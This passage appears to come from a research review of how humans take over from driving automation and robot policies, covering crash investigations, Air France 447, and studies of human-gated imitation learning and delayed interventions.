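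In 135 incidents, NHTSA could also tell what the driver did. The driver braked only in the last second or not at all in 82% of them, and steered only in the last second or not at all in 78%. The drivers had satisfied Autopilot's own checks on their attention. The percentages suggest that when supervision fails on the road, the correction is usually missing or very late. They don't measure how often supervision fails, because drivers who respond in time rarely appear in crash files.

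Another 111 crashes apparently began with an unintended takeover. The driver turned the wheel far enough to switch off the automatic steering, but the cruise control kept running, and the driver seems not to have realised that nobody was steering. Of the 55 that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds. The same confusion could affect human-gated training. If an operator nudges the controls and takes over without noticing, the software will store the robot's next few seconds as a human correction.

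Tesla's Autopilot resisted when the driver adjusted the steering, and then switched off. Other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thinks Tesla's design can discourage drivers from intervening. A robot operator who has to restart the policy after every small adjustment has a similar reason to leave small mistakes uncorrected.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a 2024 crash in San Antonio in which a Ford steering itself at 75 mph hit a stopped car in its lane and killed the other driver. The road was straight and lit, and the stopped car was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and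 8 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds he looked up three times, for no more than about a second in total, and he never braked or steered.

The camera that monitored his eyes registered no problem in those 5 seconds. It sounded an alarm only after 5 continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The software therefore classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. In a second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. The camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Engineers might want to use eye tracking to decide when a supervisor's inaction counts as approval, but a system like this one would have wrongly counted it as approval here.

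A car's own warnings can fail too. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's level 2 system for city streets and motorways. The system relies on cameras, which work poorly in glare or airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Robot-gated training has the same weakness when the robot uses the failing sensors to estimate its own reliability.

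Many failed takeovers are missing from these files. Tesla receives automatic data mainly for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. If a driver takes over, steers badly and crashes six seconds later, the crash isn't counted, even though Merat and colleagues found that steering can take 35 to 40 seconds to settle after a takeover.

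### Ordinary takeovers

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, by Yuhang Wang and Hao Zhou, presents a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of level 2 cars. The dataset includes takeovers whether or not anything went wrong, with video and vehicle data for 10 seconds before and after each one.

About 60% of these were turns, lane changes or stops at traffic lights and signs. In many of them the driver wanted to do something the system wasn't meant to do. A training method that treats every takeover as a sign of bad driving by the system would mislabel such cases. Sorting them afterwards is laborious and uncertain. When members of the research team labelled 325 clips a second time without seeing the first labels, the two sets of labels matched for only 79% of the clips.

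Wang and Zhou then looked at takeovers in which the car was following its lane or another vehicle. In 2,031 of them, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. About a quarter of the conflicts had not resolved within five seconds.

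The drivers may have done nothing wrong, since brakes take time to work and the vehicle ahead may have been slowing down. But the situation often gets worse at the start of a normal, successful correction, so software that judged corrections by whether they helped immediately would reject many good ones.

The dataset also gives a clue to when people step in. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of braking to how people drove after taking over, and used it to simulate what a person would have done just before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing the gap faster, relative to the size of the gap, than the simulated driver would have. Supervisors may therefore judge a machine partly by how they would drive themselves. Adding this comparison improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

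Because Wang and Zhou built the collection around takeovers, it can't show how often drivers should have intervened and didn't. Volunteers who record their own drives contributed part of the data, and they may be more interested in the technology than most drivers.

### Air France 447

Professional training does not guarantee a good correction. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected because it had no reliable readings, leaving two co-pilots in control. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalls, which happen when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

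The aircraft was flying normally at that moment, and the pilots could have kept it level by holding its pitch and engine power steady. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but he went on pulling back for most of the descent. The captain returned from a rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the problem either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

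The warnings may have made the situation harder to understand. When the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the data and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid again and the warning came back.

Judged on the three decisions in a correction, the pilots took over promptly but did the wrong thing. A policy trained on this takeover would have received minutes of wrong expert labels, nearly all with the same error. One disaster can't show how common such errors are, and other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely. But this disaster does show that a machine can correctly detect that it needs help, hand over a manageable situation and still receive a disastrous correction.

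### Better automation and weaker supervision

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." One of them is that automation leaves people to handle the situations it can't, while taking away the practice and involvement they need to do so. This suggests that people get worse at supervising a machine as it becomes more reliable.

Experiments on rare hazards support part of this argument. The NTSB cites an experiment in which half of the scenes contained a hazard, and both older and younger people needed less than half a second of video to detect it with 80% accuracy. In another experiment, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and people who got only a brief look at the scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, and a supervisor usually watches for longer. Still, people seem to overlook things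 they have little reason to expect.

Owners of automated cars describe a similar change in themselves. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 103 Tesla users, who had used Autopilot for more than two years on average. Many said that they had become more relaxed about watching the road and holding the wheel. Some reported letting their minds wander, hanging weights on the wheel to satisfy the car's checks, or falling asleep. Seventy-three people said that Autopilot made driving less work, while 25 said that FSD Beta, which was unfinished and made more mistakes, made it more work.

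This fits Bainbridge's argument, but FSD Beta also drove in cities, where anyone would have to concentrate harder. The interviews are self-reports, mostly from people recruited through online Tesla communities, and 47 of them said Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings. Nordhoff and colleagues also cite earlier research in which automation sometimes raised situation awareness and sometimes lowered it.

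Observation confirms some of what drivers say. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 people through their first month with Autopilot. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a summary by the US insurers' road-safety institute (IIHS), reports that many Autopilot users quickly learned the timing of the attention reminders. Some then carried on with other activities and responded just often enough to stop the alerts. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial of a Volvo that helped with steering. Later in that trial, drivers were more likely to take their eyes or hands off the driving with the system on than when driving manually. These studies show the effect of getting used to a machine,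 but they don't compare more reliable machines with less reliable ones.

The California records come closer to such a comparison, because the cars improved while people tested them. Dixit and colleagues found that takeover times rose as the companies accumulated miles, and they attribute this to growing trust. But the correlations were only 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation. In months when the automation failed more often per mile, drivers also took over more often on their own initiative (correlation 0.73). Dixit and colleagues interpret this as a loss of trust, although harder roads could have increased both the failures and the takeovers.

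The evidence is fairly good that people watch a machine less closely as they get used to it. The evidence that reliability itself causes this decline is weaker. Attention seems to decline much less among trained supervisors than among car owners.

Even a moderate decline in how reliably supervisors catch mistakes would matter for training. Suppose a robot makes 20 mistakes an hour and its supervisor misses 10% of them, which gives 18 takeovers and 2 missed mistakes. After some training, the robot makes only 2 mistakes an hour, but the supervisor now misses half of them, which gives 1 takeover and 1 missed mistake. Takeovers have fallen by a factor of 18 but mistakes by a factor of only 10, so anyone who measures progress by the number of takeovers, as *DeMaVLA* does, would overestimate it.

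The supervisor in this example misses fewer mistakes in total than before, which is still an improvement. But the remaining mistakes are harder to remove. A method that treats inaction as approval would have recorded a tenth of the mistakes as good behaviour at first, and would now record half. If the supervisor missed 57% of them, as in the experiment with rare hazards, the method would record most of the mistakes as good behaviour.

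Replacing the supervisor may not help much if supervising itself makes people inattentive. But people tend to blame the supervisor anyway. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people about a crash in which an automated car suddenly handed over control. Respondents recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not hold the driver any less responsible, even when the driver's mind had wandered unintentionally.

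## Studies of people correcting robots during training

People who correct a robot while it learns make many of the same mistakes as drivers, and their equipment causes others. In one experiment, nearly a third of takeovers left a simulated robot further from finishing its task than before. Still, robots trained on takeovers have often done better than robots trained on a similar amount of extra demonstrations.

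### Labelling a drone's flight

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Stéphane Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger, which Ross had recently introduced, to train a real 420-gram drone to fly between trees at up to 1.5 metres per second with a single camera. A pilot first flew the drone by hand. In later rounds the policy flew it, while the pilot used a joystick to record the commands they would have given, which had no effect on the drone.

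The pilot could easily choose between left and right but, without seeing the drone respond, often turned too far. Ross and colleagues warn that performance can fall quickly once a policy starts to copy such labels. The labels improved after they added a line to the pilot's camera image. The line moved with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go.

Reaction time was another problem, because the pilot had to respond to whatever the drone had just done. Ross and colleagues therefore let the pilot label recordings played at a third of their real speed. If a pilot takes 0.6 seconds to react, the drone might travel 90 centimetres in a recording played at real speed before the pilot responds, but only 30 in the slowed one.

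Neither change could help with obstacles the pilot couldn't see. In a park with few trees, the pilot couldn't tell branches from the background in the low-resolution image, and branches and leaves accounted for 32% of the drone's failures there. Training still worked fairly well. After three rounds in a denser forest, the drone flew about 40 metres between failures, compared with about 80 for the pilot. Ross and colleagues describe the kinds of labelling errors that occurred but don't measure how often they occurred.

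### Labels compared with demonstrations

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested whether people's corrections of a robot's own attempts are worth collecting. Ten students familiar with robotics taught an arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then taught the robot in two ways. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, they watched 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed and used a mouse to show what it should have done.

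The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, and those trained partly on labels in about 40%. This may be because the robot's mistakes led to harder situations, in which it had to back up or change direction quickly, so the network had more to learn from the same number of examples.

The labels were also unreliable. Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to perform the task five times and then reproduce their own actions with the labelling tool. The correlation between their actions and their labels was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. This mismatch cannot be due to the robot's mistakes, because the students were labelling their own demonstrations.

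Random errors alone would probably not have put labelling at a disadvantage. In a simulation, Laskey and colleagues replaced each of a perfect supervisor's labels with a random action 30% of the time. Labelling and demonstrating both needed more data to reach the supervisor's level, but one took about as much as the other. The students' errors may have been more systematic, like the drone pilot's excessive turns. Two rounds of labelling may also have been too few. Either way, the result applies to labels that people enter afterwards with a mouse, and corrections could be much better when people take over with working controls.

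### The HG-DAgger experiment

Kelly and colleagues cite this study to argue that people need real control to give good labels. They tested human gating on a two-lane road where the policy had to weave between stationary cars spaced about 30 metres apart. They ran some tests in a simulator and others in a real car with simulated obstacles.

Every policy began with 10,000 labels from ordinary human driving. Five further rounds each added about 2,000 more. These came from more ordinary driving, from the DAgger variant that randomly switches control between person and policy, or from takeovers. In the real car, over roughly a kilometre of driving per policy, the results were:

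| Training | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger with random switching | 1 | 1 |
| Human-gated takeovers | 0 | 0 |

The human-gated policy's steering was also 21% closer to human steering than DAgger's was, by a measure that compares how often each steering angle occurs. Kelly and colleagues say they collected too little data in the real car to draw firm conclusions. The difference between one collision and none could be due to chance.

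The simulator results provide some indirect evidence about the quality of the labels. DAgger's performance became unstable in the later rounds, when the person's steering was less likely to take effect (the probability fell from 85% in the first round to about 44% in the fifth). Kelly and colleagues suspect that the person experienced this as lag and gave worse labels. However, the policy was also in control more of the time and may have reached harder situations, so the cause is ambiguous, as it is in Laskey and colleagues' study.

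Later robotics projects kept human gating and put much of their effort into making the switch easier. Wu and colleagues built a pair of "leader" arms that the operator moves and the robot copies. While the policy is in control, motors keep the leader arms in the same position as the robot's arms, so the operator can take hold of them at any moment. The leader arms also let the operator feel some of the forces on the robot. On a task of transporting industrial parts, a policy trained on 10 demonstrations and 10 corrected runs succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for one trained on 20 demonstrations.

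*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a project with 96 robots, also uses human gating. It trains on short sequences of actions and discards any that the person did not perform from beginning to end, to reduce the influence of hesitation and abrupt adjustments. This removes sequences that include a switch between robot and human control, but it would not remove hesitation that continues after the person has taken over.

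### When people step in

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured both the timing and the quality of takeovers. Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned by trial and error to do three tasks that involved picking up and placing objects. They watched the arm from two camera angles and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a kind of three-dimensional joystick. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and a person was in control for roughly 40,000 of them.

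Teegavarapu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a reference policy and a value function for each task, which they used to judge what was happening at each step. The only reward was for success, and it shrank the longer success took. If the reward shrinks by 1% per step, a state 50 steps from success has a value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and a state 100 steps away has a value of about 0.37. The value can therefore be used to estimate how much more time the reference policy would need.

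Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that people take over from a robot in response to a lack of progress over time. Takeovers differed from other moments in the recent trend, because the value had usually levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. Some earlier models of supervisors assumed that people step in when the robot chooses a bad action, but the robot's actions scored nearly the same when people took over as at other moments.

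The rule for predicting interventions was tested on data not used to fit the model. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted.

| Rule for predicting interventions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress is poor | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Latest action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at people's actual rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

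The progress rule is clearly the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were still wrong, so people's decisions must depend on much that it leaves out.

The fitted rule's threshold is also a large drop, a fall in value of 0.158 over nine steps. With the 1% discount, a robot that had been 50 steps from success would now be about 80 steps away, which sounds more like dropping an object than stalling. Participants may also have behaved partly as the researchers expected. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. The finding is less surprising if participants were instructed to do this.

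Still, a supervisor who waits until progress falters will usually step in after the action that caused the trouble, so the recording doesn't show how to avoid it, as in the example of the drifting car.

Experienced operators may wait longer before correcting a robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same four runs of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants could intervene once per run by giving the robot a new point to head for. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, often because the robot had stalled or come close to an obstacle. Jiang and colleagues think that people who knew how such robots behave gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Only five participants counted as experienced, and the robot was not learning. But if experts are equally patient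 during training, their corrections may begin later than novices' corrections.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Xiru Zhu, David Meger and Gregory Dudek describe human experts who sometimes intervened late while supervising a policy that drove a simulated car through traffic. Sometimes the experts failed to react in time. Sometimes they could see the car slowly going wrong but apparently waited to see whether it would recover. In other cases they took control too late to prevent a crash. The researchers had given the experts a target for how much error to tolerate, which rose as the policy improved, but they report that delays also occurred naturally. They don't say how often each kind of delay occurred.

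### How good the corrections were

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored the actions people took during takeovers. They used the value function to estimate the number of steps to success if the person's action comes first and the reference policy does the rest, then divided this by the estimated number if the reference policy acts throughout. A perfect action scores 1, and an action that raises the estimate from 20 steps to 30 scores 1.5.

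Actions during takeovers had an average score of 3.16, compared with 1.91 for actions in ordinary demonstrations. By this measure, every participant was less efficient when correcting the robot than when performing the task from the start.

A second score covers whole takeovers. It is the drop in the estimated number of steps to success, divided by the number of steps the takeover lasted. If a person controls the robot for 20 steps and the estimate falls from 60 steps to 50, the score is 0.5. The reference policy would have scored about 1. About 83% of takeovers scored below 1, and 30% scored below zero, meaning the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over.

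Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared each human action with the robot's action in the same situation. The human action had the higher value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. If the two were equally good, the figure would be about 50%, so by this measure the least successful participant's corrections were barely better than no correction. However, the measure doesn't include how much better or worse each human action was. A person who is slightly slower than the robot half the time, but otherwise saves it from failure, would still be a useful teacher.

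These results are hard to reconcile with training methods that treat every human action as correct. They also can't be used as the share of wrong labels in DAgger's bound, because an action that takes a little longer than the best one may still be acceptable to copy.

### Limits of the value score

The scores are only as accurate as the value function, which Teegavarapu and colleagues trained alongside a single reference policy. Many tasks have several good solutions, and the reference policy may have learned only one. Suppose an arm can grasp an object from either side, but the reference policy always grasps from the right and a person moves the arm towards the left. The score measures how well the task would go if the reference policy took over after this one action. The person may therefore lose points for starting a grasp that would have worked, because the reference policy would move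 the arm back to the right.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of such differences. In the situations where people had intervened, the preferred actions of the robot's fully trained policy had values at least as high as the human actions. Yet the people and the trained policies both succeeded in about 70 to 80% of attempts. They take this to mean that the people and the policies often solved the tasks differently. A difference in speed could also explain the results, because a slow method and a fast one can succeed equally often.

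Valid corrections can still mislead a robot that averages its labels. If an expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the average can steer the robot into it. So the score may underrate people's judgment but still be a reasonable sign that their corrections are less useful for simple imitation.

The average of 3.16 also needs careful interpretation, because it probably comes largely from situations close to success, where losing a few steps has a large effect on the ratio. When success is 100 steps away, one action, which lasts a single step, can hardly triple the remaining time unless it causes something like a dropped object. Errors in the value function may also contribute to the average, since these functions tend to be less reliable for actions that were rare in training.

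Corrections are also not fully comparable with demonstrations, because people intervene when something has gone wrong, and those situations may be harder to handle well. Part of the difference between 3.16 and 1.91 may therefore come from harder situations rather than from people performing worse because they have just taken over. This makes little difference for training, because those are the situations in which the robot needs labels.

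### Taking over a body and its hands

Humanoid robots are much harder to take over than an arm whose position and gripper are all that a person controls with a SpaceMouse. *ROVE* (2026) describes how XPENG Robotics trained a humanoid to wipe a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. One person watches the robot and pauses it when failure seems near. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment, then matches the robot's pose as closely as possible. The robot begins to follow this person's movements only when they are ready.

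Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the robot's hand back or spent time getting used to its position before they made progress. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and attributes it partly to the equipment. The operator cannot feel what the robot touches, and the software imperfectly translates human movements to a robot body with different proportions and joint limits.

A policy trained by HG-DAgger, which copied all the human actions, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated as the operators had. The recordings did contain useful behaviour. *ROVE*'s own method, which does not treat every human action as good, used the same kind of data and raised success at wiping the whiteboard from 45% to 80% over three rounds.

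*ROVE* also tested where to mark the point at which the robot's failure ends and the recovery starts, which its training method uses. The robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials (65%) when this mark came after the adaptation stage and in 10 of 20 (50%) when it came at the start of the takeover. The difference is consistent with the hesitant behaviour of the HG-DAgger policy, but with so few trials it is weak evidence by itself.

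Robot hands create a more abrupt problem. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a robot with two arms and two hands, each hand with 21 joint movements. The operator wore gloves that recorded finger positions. In the usual setup, the robot's hand adopts the pose of the operator's hand as soon as the operator takes over, so if the robot is gripping a drill and the operator's hand is relaxed, the robot's fingers open. Li and colleagues call this a gesture jump, and in their tests it often made the robot drop a tool or release the drill's trigger.

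They solved most of the problem by transferring only the changes in the operator's finger positions after the takeover, so the robot's grip stays the same until the operator's fingers move. On one task this reduced the jump by 99.8%. The new method also helped operators after the takeover, reducing failed grasps from eight to one in ten trials of picking up and placing parts. One operator's average time fell from 44 seconds to 40, and the other's from 62 to 46. Much of the original gap between them apparently came from how well each coped with the equipment rather than from skill.

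Even a gradual transition to human control can affect the data. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) points out that when the operator's pose does not match the robot's, the recording includes movements that only align the two. A policy could learn these movements as part of the task. To prevent this, the paper's system returns the robot to a slightly earlier position, has the operator match the pose before taking over, and blends the two hand commands for two seconds.

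Li and colleagues added one hour of new data to 20 hours of demonstrations. Policies completed more of three long tasks when the added hour contained takeovers and smaller corrections, collected with the better interface, than when it contained more demonstrations, although each policy had only ten test runs per task. The researchers still list "panic-induced noise" in human interventions among the problems they have not solved.

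Operators can also be imprecise about when they end a takeover. *AutoIntervene* (2026) notes that manual handback depends on the operator's judgement and on when they press a button, so a correction can continue into situations the policy already handles. Across seven tasks, takeovers with manual handback still improved the policy more than additional full demonstrations did. Automatic handback led to even greater improvement.

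These results differ from Laskey and colleagues' finding that demonstrations were better. The most obvious difference between the studies is that Laskey and colleagues' students entered labels without controlling the robot, whereas Li and colleagues' operators could see and adjust the effects of their actions. That supports Kelly and colleagues' argument, although the robots, tasks and networks also differed. *ROVE* shows that control is not enough when the operator has trouble using it.

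### Comparison with driving

The tendency to wait appears in both fields. Drivers on the Swedish test track saw an object and expected the car to avoid it. The experts supervising Zhu and colleagues' simulated car watched it go wrong, hoping it would recover.

People are again unsteady when they first take control, and time pressure cannot fully explain this. Drivers in Merat and colleagues' study steered unsteadily even after calm handovers, and the humanoid's operator needed to adapt despite having prepared while the robot stood still. A pause helps a person understand the situation, but they may still have to move the machine to learn how it responds.

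Overcorrection can have different causes. A driver who reacts late has to swerve hard because little time remains, so acting earlier would help. The drone pilot turned too far because nothing showed the effect of the joystick, and needed better feedback.

Some errors have no close counterpart in ordinary driving. A car's steering wheel normally turns with its front wheels, even when the automation is steering, so a driver who takes over starts from the car's current course. An operator controlling a robot with gloves has no such physical link to it, and taking over can disturb a grip that had been fine. Operators can also run out of room for their own arms. Li and colleagues' operators sometimes had to disconnect in the middle of a correction, move their hands back to a comfortable position and reconnect.

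Equipment causes some of the errors, so engineers can remove them, as Wu and colleagues did with leader arms and Li and colleagues did with relative finger movements. For the same reason, an error rate measured on one robot does not easily apply to another. The finding that 30% of takeovers set the task back comes from a simulated arm controlled with a SpaceMouse. The figure could be much lower with leader arms or higher with a humanoid.

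The robot studies provide little evidence on how often people miss mistakes altogether. Driving researchers can count misses because they stage the hazard and know when the driver should have acted. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, the progress rule predicted many interventions that people did not make. In some of those cases the person may have overlooked a mistake, but in others they may have chosen to wait, or the value function may have been wrong.

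## Experiments that vary when the correction begins

Studies of people correcting robots can't isolate the effect of a late takeover, because people who step in late may also face harder situations and correct less smoothly. Researchers therefore replace the person with a program that can always supply a good action, and vary when it steps in. In these experiments, policies learned less when the program took over long after an error or long before one.

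### Why the expert is a program

People can't keep the timing of their interventions constant. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of failing robots five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed between viewings by over a third of a second, and 13% of one operator's differed by more than 3.3 seconds. An experimenter who asked people to be exactly one second late would therefore get a wide range of delays. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) say they simulated the supervisor because they couldn't control this timing in people.

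A programmed expert is usually a policy trained on the same task by reinforcement learning, or a planner that reads the positions of all objects directly from the simulator. It can step in whenever the experimenter chooses, without the stress a person might feel when starting late. In their training experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead let people decide when to intervene and had a trained policy supply the corrective actions. This keeps skill constant while people control the timing, which is useful for comparing training methods but can't show the effect of a particular delay.

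### Delay after an error

Zhu, Meger and Dudek, whose human experts sometimes stepped in late while supervising a simulated car, also ran a controlled test in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. They model the supervisor as someone who keeps a running total of the policy's recent errors. Every action has a cost c, which is zero if the action is ideal. The supervisor takes over at step t when the costs over a window of w past steps add up to more than a threshold α:

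c(t − w) + … + c(t) > α

The threshold is low for an attentive supervisor and high for a distracted one. Suppose a car drifts off its line and the cost of its actions starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.01 at each step. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.5 takes over at the 10th step. One with a threshold of 2 takes over at the 20th, when the cost per action is twice as high. A sudden error with a cost of 3 would make both take over immediately. But if the cost stayed at 0.01 per step and w was 30, the total would never exceed 0.31 and neither would intervene. The model can therefore produce missed corrections as well as late ones, as when some drivers on the Swedish test track ignored a slow drift.

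Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay using a standard simulated humanoid that has to walk without falling. The humanoid is too difficult for people to control, so a trained policy served as the expert. The penalty for an action was its squared distance from the expert's action. They used human-gated training on three sets of expert data that were equal in size but differed in average delay. The ± figures are one standard deviation.

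| Delay | Reward | Termination score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 ± 194 | 2.14 ± 0.72 |
| Average | 3714 ± 310 | 4.33 ± 1.79 |
| High | 3343 ± 323 | 6.69 ± 1.89 |

The reward fell by 20% from low to high delay, and the termination score, which reflects how often runs ended early, roughly tripled. The score has no stated unit, so it is useful only for comparing rows. Late takeovers made the policy worse overall, even if they also made it more robust by adding variety to the data.

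Delay may not explain the whole difference. A supervisor with a high threshold also ignores small errors altogether, so the three datasets probably contain corrections of different mistakes.

Pronovost and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the trigger the same and adding a fixed delay. Their simulated supervisor pressed an emergency stop a set number of steps after the policy made a bad enough mistake. The policy received only this signal and no corrective actions. With the delay, a method that learns purely by avoiding stops did worse, because a later stop is harder to trace to the action that caused it. A method that also kept the policy close to its original behaviour was largely unaffected.

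An experiment with a simulated car suggests how much information a late takeover leaves out. In *Learning from Mistakes*, by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), a programmed expert took over when it predicted a collision within one second, when the driving policy failed to slow down within half a second of the expert's signal to slow down, or when the car was stuck in heavy traffic. Because the policy generates text describing its intention before it acts, Gao and colleagues could label the last second before each takeover with a warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision, even though the expert had not driven during that second.

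They measured safety by the average time to collision with road users ahead. Training on the takeovers alone raised it from 7.23 to 7.53 seconds, and adding the warnings raised it to 7.99. So the second before the takeover contributed more to the safety margin than the takeover itself. That second made little difference to the overall driving score, which rose from 86.73 to 87.25.

### Learning from late takeovers

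Expert Intervention Learning deals with the missing lead-up by marking a fixed stretch before each takeover as bad. Zhu and colleagues tried this with people supervising a car on a simulated four-lane highway, and the resulting policy crashed or left the road on every run. When people take a long time to intervene, the stretch before a takeover contains both good and bad driving. Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, tries to separate the good driving from the bad.

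1. The expert rates each takeover in hindsight. A 1 means that the car had made a minor mistake, a 2 that it would have crashed within ten steps or had missed a clear opportunity, a 3 that only immediate action could save it, and a 4 that it had crashed or was beyond saving. The rating serves as the threshold α.
2. Software cuts the runs into short segments and pairs segments that ended in a takeover with segments that didn't. It treats the takeover segment as worse, provided its threshold was at least as high as the other segment's.
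3. A neural network learns to assign a cost to every action, so that the total is higher for the worse segment of each pair.
4. The software also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the network to output the size of the noise, which keeps the costs realistic.
5. Engineers retrain the policy from scratch to copy the expert wherever the expert was driving, and to choose low-cost actions in all states.

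The condition in step 2 prevents unfair comparisons. If a supervisor with a threshold of 3 took over, the total error must have been higher than in a segment that a supervisor with a threshold of 2 let pass. The reverse comparison doesn't show which segment had the higher total error, because a strict supervisor may interrupt driving that a lenient one would have allowed.

Step 3 models the probability that segment A is worse than segment B as e^A / (e^A + e^B), where A and B are the segments' total costs. Totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the costs to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. Nobody has to identify the action that caused the trouble, because training gives a high cost to actions that often precede takeovers and a low cost to those that are just as common in uninterrupted driving.

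The table shows the highway results. A run counts as terminated if the car hit another vehicle or left the road, and distance is in the simulator's units.

| Training method | Share of runs terminated | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human-gated training (HG-DAgger) | 0.85 | 509.5 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 129.7 |
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 0.34 | 927.7 |
| – without extra unsupervised runs | 0.50 | 832.9 |
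| – with noisy ratings | 0.58 | 705.7 |
| – without step 4 | 0.99 | 380.9 |

The full method also learned from runs that nobody supervised, which HG-DAgger cannot use, so the fairer comparison is 0.50 against 0.85, still a large improvement. The highway task suited the method because the early policies were poor and produced more than 2,200 takeovers to learn from. The gain was smaller at a simulated roundabout, where the share of terminated runs fell from 0.36 to 0.24, and smaller still at an intersection, where it fell from 0.45 to 0.40.

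On the humanoid, the method scored 3863 with high-delay data from only 150 takeovers, compared with 3344 for HG-DAgger. That recovers about 60% of the reward lost to the high delay in the earlier comparison. However, the program had access to its exact threshold, and people don't know their own thresholds exactly.

Replacing the experts' own ratings with noisy ones, which were simply the experts' targets for how much error to tolerate, raised the share of terminated runs from 0.34 to 0.58. The method therefore needs supervisors who can judge in hindsight how late they intervened. Zhu and colleagues assume that supervisors can do this but do not test it. The method also gets no rating for a mistake the supervisor never noticed, unless the run ended in a crash, which the software rates as a 4 in unsupervised runs.

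### Taking over before anything has gone wrong

Delaying a correction can improve the data. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to make a simulated arm open a drawer, grasp an object and put it in place. They then changed the object's pose, so the policy had to relearn only the grasp. A programmed expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the task. For each takeover step, they trained a separate copy of the policy on the same number of expert actions. The copy trained on immediate takeovers succeeded in 42% of tests, and the copy trained on takeovers at step 80 succeeded in 78%.

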